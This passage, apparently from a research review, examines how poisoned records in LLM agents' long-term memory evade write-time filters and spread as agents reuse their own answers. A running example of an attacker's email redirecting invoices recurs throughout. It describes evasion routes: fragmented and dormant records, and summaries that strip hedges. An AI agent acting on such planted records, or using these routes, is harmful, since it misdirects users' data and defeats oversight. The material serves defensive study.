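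Measurements on two existing memory libraries also suggest that keeping more information can make attacks more successful without improving answers. Mem0 kept 37% of the units and LangMem kept 75%. With their conflict-handling features switched off, both supported correct answers to about 53% of questions, but attacks succeeded 33% of the time on Mem0 and 47% on LangMem. The libraries also differ in other ways, so this is only supporting evidence.

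### Screening records at the point of writing

A designer can also keep an open rule and add a filter that inspects each candidate record. The simplest filters look for wording that resembles commands. Motwani found that a keyword filter made no difference on any model, because the text that persisted was the model's own notes. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. PromptArmor, the best off the shelf, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable instruction patterns but only 42.5% of those that didn't. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

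*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests a memory system that screens every write in four stages, the last of which uses an LLM. The system accepted all 360 false statements that Karunanidhi submitted in ordinary conversational language, although in a separate test it caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter wouldn't solve this, because it would need the right answer to recognise a wrong one from its text alone, which would make the memory unnecessary.

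That argument applies to filters that examine only the candidate record. A filter can do more by comparing it with what is already in memory, and *MemPoison* includes a simple check of this kind. It scores each new record against the trusted ones:

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × mismatch in names or addresses + 0.20 × update wording

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the check rejects the record if its highest score exceeds 0.58. Suppose the office assistant's memory contains the user's real billing address. The email's claim shares 60% of its words with that record, gives a different address and uses a word such as "replace". It scores 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check rejects it. If the user has never given a billing address, the same claim has nothing to overlap or conflict with and scores only about 0.20.

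Gaps in what the user has told the agent are a serious weakness. On five of the six models in Motwani's undefended runs, planted values succeeded more often when they supplied details the user had never given than when they contradicted the user. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, the rates were 86% and 42%.

MemPoison measures how well write-time checks work on 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. In 353 cases, a single record is openly harmful. In 253, the attacker spreads a false claim over several records that look harmless on their own and mislead the agent only together. In the other 621, the record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a month-end report. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

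| Defence | One harmful record | Fragments that combine | Dormant record | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check described above | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| LLM that judges each record | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Prompt-injection detector (PromptGuard) | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
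| Consistency check, unusual-record filter and ranking by source | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

The consistency check removed 89% of the corruption from single harmful records, but only 56% from fragments and 64% from dormant records. When the first fragment arrives, the others don't exist yet, so neither the fragment nor the memory contains anything wrong. The harm from a dormant record depends on a request the user hasn't made yet. Even a better detector can't solve this by checking one record at one moment, because the necessary information isn't available then.

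The check still helps at these levels because it compares each fragment with earlier memory. It may reject a later fragment that conflicts with a trusted record, and one missing fragment can make the attack fail. But a filter strict enough to stop every harmless-looking fragment would also reject legitimate records that resemble them.

MemPoison tests the extreme case, a control that rejects every new record. Corruption fell to 3.7%, but the agents answered only 2.2% of questions correctly when the answer depended on a legitimate update. The researchers set the adjustable filters to keep 85% of clean records. Without an attacker, accuracy was about 94% with or without the consistency check. But the clean background records went into memory without passing through this check, so accuracy doesn't measure how often a user would miss a new fact that the check had rejected.

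Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how filtering affects ordinary conversations with no attacker. Screening every turn with an LLM blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) and increased token use by 1.5%. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The conversations contained no supplier emails or tool results, so filtering might do more harm to an office assistant that reads such material all day.

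### What stricter rules give up

A designer can restrict writes by topic, format, or source, or require the user's approval, instead of relying on a filter. The restrictions can also vary with the stakes, since a billing address needs more protection than a preferred font.

The system prompt can **narrow the scope** of memory by listing what the assistant may remember, such as working hours, file formats and report layouts, instead of asking it to remember whatever is important. Dash and colleagues call precise, limited write policies the simplest first line of defence, and the experiment by Zang and colleagues supports saving less. But the assistant then forgets useful things that the designer didn't foresee. The list also doesn't keep out false information on permitted topics, so an assistant that has to remember billing addresses can still save a false one.

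**Typed fields.** The system can replace free text with fields that accept only one kind of value, such as an email address for billing. These fields can't hold a standing instruction to copy documents to an outsider. In Motwani's undefended runs, such instructions succeeded 96% of the time on Llama 4 Maverick and 30% on GPT-6 Luna, but never on the other four models. An address field will still accept a false address, however. Typed fields also leave out reasons and exceptions, such as a rule that invoices above a certain amount go to the accountant first, and they are a poor fit for procedures.

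*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes a more elaborate design that stores the original evidence first and derives a fact only after validating it against typed signals and its source. An investigator can then trace a false fact back to the email it came from. According to the survey, this design takes more storage and time, and no benchmark has measured how much.

**User confirmation.** Motwani tested a system that asks the user about an outside fact when an action first depends on it, then treats the answer as the user's statement. With no attacker, this took 15 exchanges with the user over 105 requests (14%). The number of exchanges grows with the number of different outside facts the agent relies on, not with the number of requests. Asking when each fact is written to memory would presumably take more exchanges, because it would include facts that no later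 task needs.

How well confirmation works depends on how carefully the user checks each request. On Llama 4 Maverick, 4.7% of planted items succeeded when the simulated user approved one bad request in ten, and 15.3% succeeded when the user approved half. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look it up in the attacker's email. In MPBench, OpenClaw's highest write rate, 68%, came from planted commands that took effect when the user gave an ordinary "yes" in conversation. The request for approval should therefore be a separate step that shows the exact record and its source.

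**Blocking all writes from untrusted content** is the strictest of the four and would stop the false invoice preference. Zang and colleagues tested a similar rule that kept every record from an untrusted source out of later searches. It reduced attacks through tool results to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, but gave limited protection against an attack through the user's side of the conversation.

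How much accuracy a system loses by excluding untrusted sources depends on how much of its useful evidence comes from them. Karunanidhi tested a worst case in which all the evidence needed to answer the questions came from untrusted sources, using a ranking that in effect excluded them. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so a system that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted sources would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. An assistant that mostly reads email could lose much more.

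The rule also requires the software to know where each record came from. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), Louck assumes that a trusted component labels every write by the channel it arrived through, never by its content, and all of the paper's security guarantees depend on those labels being correct. The agent's own notes are difficult to label. After reading the email, the assistant may write in its own words that the user prefers the new address. If the software labels this note as the agent's own work, the attacker's claim gets around the rule. Motwani's system therefore treats everything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. This closes the loophole, but it also marks legitimate facts that the agent noted in that session as untrusted.

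## Storing the agent's own answers as future examples

An agent with experience memory can store each finished task with its answer or the steps it took, then use it as a worked example when a similar request arrives. This saves effort, but it also lets a poisoned record lead to more poisoned records without further action by the attacker.

Once the office assistant has acted on the false invoice preference and saved the finished task, memory holds two records with the false address, and the assistant may retrieve either one when it handles the next invoice. MemoryDojo found such derived records in every system it tested, but its single-domain runs were too short to show what happens as the copying continues.

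### What happens when an agent stores every answer

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 or 180 example cases, and retrieved one to four similar cases per task. The researchers varied the rule for adding finished tasks to memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

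| Which finished tasks the agent adds | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Those an LLM accepts | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those that match the known correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new on the first two agents, and made almost no difference on the third. EHRAgent got about 87% of its tasks wrong when it stored everything, so most of the examples it added were bad.

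Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call *experience-following*. The more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's new answer resembles the old answer. As memory grows, the closest stored case tends to be more similar to the new task, so the agent imitates the stored answer more closely, whether or not that answer was right.

Their main evidence is that the running averages of the two similarities rise together, which could have other causes. In a more direct test, they reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, and its advantage grew over time when the original memory accepted every answer or relied on an LLM's judgement. Only the stored answers differed, so errors in those answers must have caused the gap. When the original memory accepted only good answers, the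 gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own answers than with the correct ones.

A memory full of mistakes can still be useful. With the LLM check, EHRAgent added 1,781 cases but answered only about 750 tasks correctly, so at least 58% of the added cases were wrong. Yet its accuracy was almost double that with the fixed memory. The number of bad records alone is therefore a poor measure of their effect, which also depends on how often the agent retrieves them and how readily it copies them.

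### From accidental errors to planted ones

The agents made these errors themselves while trying to do the task. In the experiment closest to planting errors, the researchers added random noise to the answers in AgentDriver's starting memory. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing new to memory. Bad examples can therefore do harm when an agent imitates them, even if it never stores the resulting answers.

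An agent will probably imitate planted errors too, since imitation depends on how similar two tasks are, not on who caused the mistake. An attacker can also target a task the agent performs often, whereas accidental errors occur wherever the agent is weak. The percentages in the table do not apply to a competent agent with one poisoned record in its memory, because they come from agents that failed many of their tasks.

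The remedy is also hard to apply to a working agent. The strictest rule compared each answer with a known correct one, as a stand-in for human review, and a working agent rarely has such an answer. Planted errors can also pass checks that catch ordinary mistakes. The misdirected invoice has the right customer and the right amount, and the email system reports that it was sent. A system that checks only whether the assistant completed the task would save it as a good example.

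### When copying outpaces dilution

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, reduced the loop to its simplest form. Memory starts with ten records of an invented company's revenue, and either one or nine of them have a wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the software draws eight records at random, a model answers a plain question about the revenue, and the answer becomes a new record. No records are deleted, and no attacker takes part after the start.

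Let n be the number of records, f the share of them that are false, and G(f) the probability that the agent's next answer is false. A false answer raises f by (1 − f)/(n + 1), and a true one lowers it by f/(n + 1). The average change is therefore (G(f) − f)/(n + 1), or approximately:

df/dt = (G(f) − f)/n

Here t counts steps. The false share of memory grows if it is lower than the share of the agent's new answers that are false. Each new answer changes this share less as memory fills up, because n is in the denominator.

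To find G(f), Chen and colleagues measured a *copy function*, the probability of a false answer given how many of the retrieved records are false. They tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. With one false record among the eight retrieved, the models gave a false answer in 0% to 5% of cases. With four, the range was 3% to 54%, and with seven it was 86% to 93%. When all eight were false, the models always gave a false answer.

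A threshold follows from this. Let k be the number of records retrieved and c the copy rate when exactly one of them is false. While false records are rare, the chance of drawing one is about k × f, and the chance of drawing two is negligible. With no false record in view, the models' measured rate of false answers was zero. So G(f) ≈ k × c × f, which gives:

df/dt ≈ (k × c − 1) × f/n

The false share grows if k × c is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, so the threshold for the copy rate is 1/k. Chen and colleagues arrive at the same threshold and, as we do, compare it with the copy rate for a single false record among the k retrieved.

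The product k × c works much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. An outbreak with a reproduction number below 1 dies out, but the number of false records cannot fall in a memory that never deletes anything. Solving the equation shows that this number grows in proportion to n raised to the power k × c, so false records grow faster than memory as a whole only when k × c is above 1.

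For an agent that retrieves five records, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Suppose the agent starts with 100 records in memory, one of them poisoned, and stores its answers to the next 300 tasks, all on the same topic. The model predicts the following averages.

| Copy rate c | k × c | Poisoned records at the end | Poisoned share at the end | False answers | False answers if it stores nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
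| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 4 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 8 | 2% | 7 | 4.5 |

At a copy rate of 0.1, storing answers helps because the agent adds mostly correct records, which dilute the poisoned one. At 0.3, storing answers increases the number of false answers by more than half. Tripling the copy rate produces seven times as many false answers because the agent also copies the false answers it has stored.

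Chen and colleagues also tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities. It correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. Because they measured the copy rate in the same runs, this result confirms that the arithmetic describes the loop but doesn't show that a designer could forecast the outcome.

A low average copy rate does not guarantee safety either. Gemma 3 27B copied a lone false record only 3% of the time in the main experiment, which gives k × c = 0.24, far below the threshold. Yet half of its 20 runs ended with mostly false memories when memory started with one false record out of ten. A memory this small gives each early answer a lot of weight, and the average may include topics on which the model copies much more often. In the main experiment, the topic accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 6%. A team that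 measures its own agent's copy rate should therefore test many topics and check those with the highest rates.

### Why similar runs end at opposite extremes

The main experiment consisted of 220 runs that began with nine false records out of ten. In 173 of them, more than half of the memory was false at the end, usually nearly all of it. In 39, the false share fell to 31% or less, and the other eight runs finished in between. The average final false share was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

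Two runs with Gemma show how this happens. In both, the first search returned seven false records and one true one. In the first run, the model answered correctly, went on to give the true figure 148 times out of 150, and finished with a memory that was 7% false. In the second run, its first answer was false, it never gave the true figure, and its memory ended up 99% false. In an earlier set of 15 runs, checking whether the false share was above or below its starting value after two steps correctly predicted the final outcome in 12. Checking at step 30 instead was no more accurate.

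The equation cannot explain this split. For four of the five models, it predicts that a false share of 90% will decline, yet 68% to 82% of their runs ended mostly false. The equation describes an average, but each run follows a single sequence of draws and answers. Chen and colleagues also found that successive answers are not independent, and they have no explanation for this.

Using a newer or larger model did not prevent the loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, although the researchers had predicted a rate below 50%. Memory was less likely to end mostly false when the model could already answer the question without it. On the real capitals, two of the models ended with a mostly false memory in 61 of 360 runs (17%) when they started from 90% false, compared with 76% for the same two models on the invented companies.

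The invented companies are probably the better guide for the office assistant, because a model won't have learned a user's billing address in training. The false share that matters is the share among records about the same question. A 90% starting point is less realistic for the memory as a whole, since one email adds one record to what may be hundreds. But if the user has never mentioned an invoice address, the attacker's claim is at first the only record on that subject, and the false share there is 100%.

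### Why early corrections count for more

Chen and colleagues then replaced 15 of the 150 answers with correct ones and varied the timing. With no corrections, 47% of runs ended mostly false. The figure was 40% when all the corrections came at the end, 33% when they were evenly spaced, and 20% when they came first. With 45 corrections, it was 7% when they came first and 47% when they came at the end, the same as with no corrections.

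Correct records help more when they are added early because they dilute a smaller memory. Adding 15 correct records to a memory of ten, nine of them false, cuts the false share from 90% to 36%, but adding the same 15 to a memory of 145 that is 90% false cuts it only to 82%. An early correction also changes what the agent reads, and therefore writes, in all later tasks.

These percentages come from only three topics. In a repeat of the test with 45 corrections on 44 topics, early corrections still worked best, but the benefit was smaller. On average, memories reached 59% of the highest possible false share with early corrections, 67% with evenly spaced ones and 77% with late ones.

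If the user notices the wrong invoice address in the first week, the memory holds only a handful of false records alongside the corrected one. Two months later it may hold dozens, and just adding the right address barely changes what the search returns, so a late correction has to remove or override the old records.

Labelling each record with its origin did not consistently help in these experiments. It cut one model's copy rate from 0.80 to 0.22 but raised another's from 0.31 to 0.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that a label helps only if it correlates with the truth. Copies of the false address could break that correlation, because they would carry the same label as the assistant's records of legitimate invoices.

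### How ranked search changes the result

Drawing records at random simplifies the mathematics, but most agents rank records by similarity. When Chen and colleagues switched to a ranked search, the outcome depended even more strongly on the initial share of false records. When one record in ten was false at the start, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, it rose from 93% to 100%. These results cover two models and ten topics.

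In a check over 59 consecutive steps, the ranking returned the same eight records every time, whereas the random draw never did. The question was always the same, so new answers rarely displaced the top records. Copies accumulated in memory but had no effect because the ranking didn't return them. The agent stayed accurate if most of the original eight records were true and stayed wrong if most were false.

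Ranked search does not always stop the copying. All three agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues retrieved the most similar cases, and errors still spread from AgentDriver's stored answers to later ones. This probably happened because the agents' tasks varied, so each finished task could become the closest match for a later one. An office assistant resembles those agents more than it resembles a model answering one question 150 times, because its record of last month's invoice to a customer will be an excellent match for this month's.

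With ranked search, the chance of retrieving a given record is no longer k/n, so the threshold of 1/k doesn't apply. If the system also deletes old records, whether the poisoning persists depends on how many new poisoned records each one produces before it is deleted. In the earlier invoice example, a surviving record misdirects eight invoices before it expires after four weeks. If one in eight leaves a note that survives and is as influential as the original, each record replaces itself on average. Above that rate, the false address can outlast any number of four-week expiry periods. A designer can estimate how many new records each one produces by planting a harmless marked record in a test system and counting its descendants.

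### Checking an answer before storing it

An obvious way to break the loop is to check each answer for consistency before saving it. Two experiments with such checks seem to contradict each other.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has an LLM rate each new fact five times, from 0 to 1, on how well the available evidence supports it, and stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. In their tests, half of the incoming facts were false, usually because of one changed detail. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, 1.2% of the stored facts were false on short synthetic texts, compared with 34.1% and 36.7% on two sets of real conversations.

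Chen and colleagues tested a cruder gate that stores the agent's answer only if it agrees with the majority of the records retrieved for the question. The gate helped or did no harm in all five models when few records were false, but it did harm when most were. In a follow-up with three models and seven new topics, the average final share of false records was between 73% and 93% without the gate and 99% in all three models with it. That is nearly the highest share possible, because the memory keeps its original true record.

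The effect reverses as the share of false records grows. If the agent draws five relevant records at random, the chance that most of them are false is about 1% when 10% of the relevant records are false, and about 99% when 90% are. At 90%, the gate accepts almost every repetition of the falsehood and rejects almost every correct answer, including those from a model that would have corrected its memory without the gate.

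The two results are compatible because the gates compared new facts with different things. On the synthetic texts, Zhang and Li's gate compared each fact with its source passage. On the conversations, it searched a memory in which the researchers had already placed the true version of every fact. Both references were correct. Chen and colleagues' gate used records that the agent had largely written itself, so its reference became less reliable as the problem grew. Chen and colleagues caution that their gate is weaker than those in real products and that the harm may not extend to better ones.

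Even with a correct reference, the gate didn't do well on the conversation tests. On the first set, it rejected 35 of 50 false facts and 21 of 50 true ones, calculated from the published rates. On the second, it rejected only 19 of 41 false facts and 3 of 41 true ones. Other models did better, with the best lowering the false share to 19%. The true facts in these tests were already in memory, so the results show how well the gate recognises repeated facts. They don't show whether it would admit new ones, and storing new facts is the main purpose of writing to memory.

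None of this was a test of poisoning, and a consistency check can react to the invoice email in several ways depending on its reference:

- If it compares the claim with the email, it accepts it, because the email really does say that the user wants invoices sent there. This kind of check catches an agent that misreads its source but not a source that lies.
- If memory already holds the user's real address and little else on the subject, the check has a good chance of rejecting the false one.
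- If memory holds no address, a check that requires support rejects the claim, but it would reject the user's genuine address too.
- After several misdirected invoices, the false address may be in the majority. The check would then turn away the user's own correction.

The last case is the most dangerous, and the remedy is to let a user's correction bypass any test of agreement with memory. Everything else should be checked against something that neither the attacker nor the agent's past answers can alter, such as the customer details in the firm's accounting system. Where no such reference exists, it is safer not to store the answer as an example. The assistant can still look up the preference each time, so a poisoned preference still does damage, but each invoice no longer adds another record that supports it.

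An intermediate option is to store what happened without the conclusions the agent drew from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent derives a faulty rule from experience, acts on it, and then derives the same rule again from the result. The error can therefore persist after the agent stops using the original rule directly. The paper's design keeps only the agent's actions and their outcomes, and works out new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs in the comparison, and the lowest average cost for LLM calls.

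For the office assistant, this would mean keeping a log of each invoice instead of a rule such as "this customer's invoices go to the new address". The log would still contain the false address, and the assistant could still infer the wrong rule from it. But if the log also records that the address first appeared in an outsider's email, which the rule leaves out, the assistant has a chance to notice that each time it decides what to do.

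## Summarising, ageing and deleting records

Memory software merges a stored record with similar ones, lowers its priority as it ages, and eventually deletes it to save space. In the formula, these retention choices mainly set s, a poisoned record's chance of survival. They can also change a, because an agent may act more readily on a claim after a summary has reworded it.

### How a summary turns a claim into a fact

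*Consolidation* means merging or summarising several records into one, which keeps memory short enough to search and read. Suppose the office assistant has two notes, one recording that an email from an unknown sender gave a new invoice address, and one recording that the user likes invoices as PDFs. A summary might be "The user wants invoices sent as PDFs to the new address", which no longer shows that the address came from an unknown sender.

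*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured how often memory products make an uncertain claim sound certain. Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem a second-hand remark that an employee, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored it as a plain fact in all ten trials, while a control that saved each message word for word never did. Both products used the same model to extract facts, so another model might keep more of the original caution.

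To test whether wording matters, Kwon had five models decide on access requests and put a false claim about Alice, who was only allowed to view files, directly into their context. When the claim stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly approved 81% of requests, the highest rate possible with that mix of requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Adding that nobody had verified the claim lowered it to 1% or less. But some hedges didn't work, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

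Naming the source had much less effect than hedging. When the flat claim came with a note that a user had stated it, four of the five models approved requests almost as often as before, and only Claude Haiku's rate fell substantially, to 47%. Even if the office assistant's summary kept the words "according to an email", they might well have little effect on the model. The source is still worth keeping, because software can enforce rules based on it even if it has little effect on the model.

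Kwon describes preserving the original hedges as good hygiene but not as a defence, since an attacker can write a confident lie, as the invoice email does. In the experiments, when the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory, none of the three models tested wrongly approved a request, and all still approved the legitimate ones. For the office assistant, the equivalent second source would be the customer details in the accounting system.

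### How a harmful summary can pass a filter

A summary can also remove the signs that a content filter detects. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with simulated online discussions in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. Each AI participant read the message it was replying to and a running summary of the discussion. The researchers ran every discussion twice, telling the first participant to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other. They kept everything else the same, including the neutral instructions for the later participants. A classifier scored each summary and reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), with 0.5 as the threshold for raising an alarm.

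Across 200 pairs of discussions with GPT-4o-mini, every summary scored below the toxicity threshold, and summaries of the hostile discussions averaged 0.085. But the replies that followed those summaries averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions, and the most toxic 5% of them scored above 0.93.

The summary wasn't responsible for the whole gap, because participants could also see the previous message. When the researchers hid that message, a gap of 0.097 remained, so the summary had some influence. But the effect varied a lot. In the summary-only test, the average rise over all later replies was only 0.012. With the previous message visible, the gap was 0.049 in discussions that branched and 0.015 with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

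Wang and colleagues then compared cleaning the text before and after summarising. Rewriting the finished summary left a gap of 0.086, while redacting or rewriting toxic messages before summarising left a gap of 0.0004 to 0.0006. They conclude that cleaning has to happen before summarising. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of timing alone, because the earlier cleaning also removed hostility from the previous message that participants read.

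The study tested hostile tone, not planted instructions. The problem probably applies to both, since a summary of an instruction may be as influential as the original and contain less for a filter to recognise. Screening text before summarising it is still better than screening it afterwards, but this remedy is less likely to work against planted instructions. A filter can recognise an insult in the original message, but Karunanidhi's tests showed that it has little to detect in a plainly worded false claim such as the invoice email.

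### When retrieval stops a record from ageing

Designers have good reason to age records, because true information goes out of date. In another of Kwon's tests, there was no attacker, and Alice really had once been an administrator. When the conversation mentioned that she had lost that access, both memory products updated their records and the agent wrongly approved none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old fact stayed in memory with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

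A system can measure a record's age from its creation or from its last use. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a "first in, first out" rule, which removes the oldest records, and a "least recently used" rule, which removes those that have gone longest without access. Many designs use the second rule because recent use suggests that a record is still helpful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version in which each retrieval updates the record's timestamp, so a frequently used memory counts as recent however old it is.

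Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use a decay rule of this type, which they take from earlier work:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ / η)^κ)

Here w is the record's weight, from 1 for fresh to 0 for stale, and Δτ is the time since the system last retrieved it successfully. The scale η sets how quickly records age, and the shape κ sets whether most of the decay comes early or late. When w drops below a threshold, the system deletes or archives the record. The formula is a Weibull function, which becomes ordinary exponential decay when κ = 1.

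Suppose the office assistant uses η = 30 days, κ = 2 and a threshold of 0.25. An unused record has a weight of 0.996 after two days and 0.37 after 30, and it crosses the threshold after about 35. Now compare two records from March:

- The false invoice preference comes up in 40% of invoice sessions. With ten invoices a week, that is four retrievals a week, so its weight is usually above 0.99. To age out, it would have to miss 50 invoices in a row, which has a chance of less than one in a billion if each search is independent.
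- The user's genuine instruction to send the accountant a list of unpaid invoices at the end of the year has no use until December. It crosses the threshold in April, and the assistant deletes it eight months before it is needed.

If the clock ran from creation instead, the false preference would also disappear after 35 days. By then, the assistant would have sent about 50 invoices and misdirected ten of them (50 × 0.4 × 0.5). With the restarting clock, it would misdirect about 104 of the 520 invoices it sends in a year, an amplification of roughly ten times.

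This result is inferred from the rule, since Lam and colleagues present a conceptual framework and ran no experiments. Elsewhere they define Δτ as the time since a record's last "valid use", which would be safer if the software could tell a valid use from a harmful one. Ageing by last use removes poisoned records that go unused for a long time because they apply only in rare situations, but it protects those that do damage every week.

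*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) comes closest to a test. Its system gives each record a score between 0 and 1. Whenever the system considers an ordinary record but doesn't select it, it multiplies the score by ρ^m, where ρ is a fixed decay rate and m counts the misses in a row, up to a limit. Selecting the record resets m to zero, and time alone doesn't change the score. If ρ = 0.9, three misses in a row multiply the score by 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.729 = 0.53. If the system selects the record after each miss, the three misses multiply it by only 0.9³ = 0.73.

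When the researchers planted misleading observations during long tasks, attacks succeeded less often with this system than with one that kept the entire history in context, and the agents completed more tasks. In separate tests without an attacker, the system answered about 10 percentage points more questions correctly and used about a third fewer prompt tokens. A memory that includes ageing can therefore be both safer and more useful than one that keeps everything in context. But the attack experiment took place within single tasks, not across sessions, and it didn't isolate the effect of resetting the count. The system also scores successful actions higher than failed ones, which would probably favour a misdirected invoice.

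*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a way to use a suspicious record without strengthening it. The design draws on the neuroscience idea that strong reactivation reinforces a memory while weak reactivation can destabilise it. It probes the agent's memory weakly to expose poisoned records, then gradually weakens them while strengthening benign ones.

### Deleting records by use or by results

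An agent can also delete records that it seldom retrieves or that lead to poor work. Xiong and colleagues tested both rules on the three agents they had used to study stored answers. Each rule has a test φ, which equals 1 if the agent should delete the record.

The frequency-based rule, which they call "periodical-based", deletes records that have had little use lately:

φ_frequency = 1 if freq(t) − freq(t′) ≤ α

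Here freq(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record up to now, freq(t′) is the number up to an earlier check, and α is the threshold a record has to exceed to be kept. For EHRAgent, the checks were 200 tasks apart and α was 0, so a single retrieval in that period was enough to keep a record from being deleted.

The history-based rule deletes records that have led to poor results:

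φ_history = 1 if freq(t) > n and (1 / freq(t)) × Σ Φ ≤ β

Φ is an evaluator's score for a task in which the agent retrieved the record, and the sum covers all such tasks. The rule compares the average score with a threshold β, but only after more than n retrievals, because an average of one or two scores is unreliable. The researchers set n to 5.

The combined rule multiplies the two tests:

φ_combined = φ_frequency × φ_history

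As printed, the combined rule deletes a record only if both tests equal 1, but the experiments probably deleted a record if either did. Requiring both should delete fewer records than using either test alone, yet on EHRAgent the combined rule left only 248 records, compared with 302 for the frequency rule and 784 for the history rule.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets. The strict evaluator compared answers with known correct ones, and the coarse evaluator relied on an LLM's judgement. The same evaluator also decided which records to add.

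| Rule | EHRAgent, strict | EHRAgent, coarse | AgentDriver, strict | AgentDriver, coarse | Network traffic, strict | Network traffic, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 31.35% (1,881) | 50.94% (1,178) | 37.04% (1,161) | 63.33% (860) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Frequency | 39.04% (302) | 30.30% (379) | 50.94% (467) | 36.39% (426) | 61.83% (148) | 59.58% (163) |
| History | 42.65% (784) | 32.04% (1,818) | 51.81% (846) | 34.02% (1,019) | 67.67% (755) | 53.08% (1,115) |
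| Combined | 42.88% (248) | 29.52% (377) | 49.81% (323) | 35.63% (372) | 63.50% (82) | 53.83% (160) |

Deleting rarely used records made memory much smaller and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Deleting records by their past results (the history rule) helped all three agents when the evaluator was strict. On EHRAgent, the combined rule raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.88% while keeping about a quarter of the records. But with the coarse evaluator, the history rule cut accuracy on network traffic from 60.67% to 53.08%. Xiong and colleagues explain that an LLM with little knowledge of the task can misjudge results and remove good examples.

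### Which rule would remove a poisoned record

These experiments had no attacker, but we can infer from the formulas how each rule would treat the office assistant's two records from March. What happens to the false preference depends on what the evaluator checks.

| Rule | False preference, if the evaluator checks only that the email went out | False preference, if the evaluator also checks the address | Genuine year-end instruction |
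|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | kept | kept | deleted |
| History | kept | deleted if the agent obeys it often enough | kept |
| Combined, either test | kept | deleted if the agent obeys it often enough | deleted |
| Combined, both tests | kept | kept | kept |

The frequency rule protects the false preference for the same reason the restarting clock does. At ten invoices a week, 200 invoices take 20 weeks, during which the assistant retrieves the false preference about 80 times and the year-end instruction not at all. The choice between "either" and "both" in the combined rule also matters, because the formula as printed never deletes a poisoned record as long as the agent keeps retrieving it.

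The history rule can remove the false preference, but only if the evaluator detects misdirected invoices. If it only checks that the email went out, every misdirected invoice raises the record's average score. If it instead checks the address against the accounting system, it can score a correct invoice 1 and a misdirected one 0. In the running example, the assistant follows the false preference half the time, so the average score is 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.7 that Xiong and colleagues used with the strict evaluator on EHRAgent, so the assistant would typically delete the record after about six retrievals and three misdirected invoices. With their coarse threshold of 0.3, it would keep the record.

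A poisoned record that the agent obeys less often is harder to remove. In MemoryDojo, agents acted on the plain payload in about 23% of the sessions in which it was in context. If nothing else goes wrong in those sessions, the record's average score is about 0.77, which is above a deletion threshold of 0.7 even with a perfect evaluator. Raising the threshold would delete the record but also more clean ones, especially since every record retrieved for a failed task gets the same low score.

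Xiong and colleagues attribute the history rule's benefit to deleting examples that looked relevant but that the agent didn't follow closely. The agent does follow a successful poisoned record closely, which is another reason not to read the strict results as evidence of protection against poisoning.

### Planted records that survived maintenance

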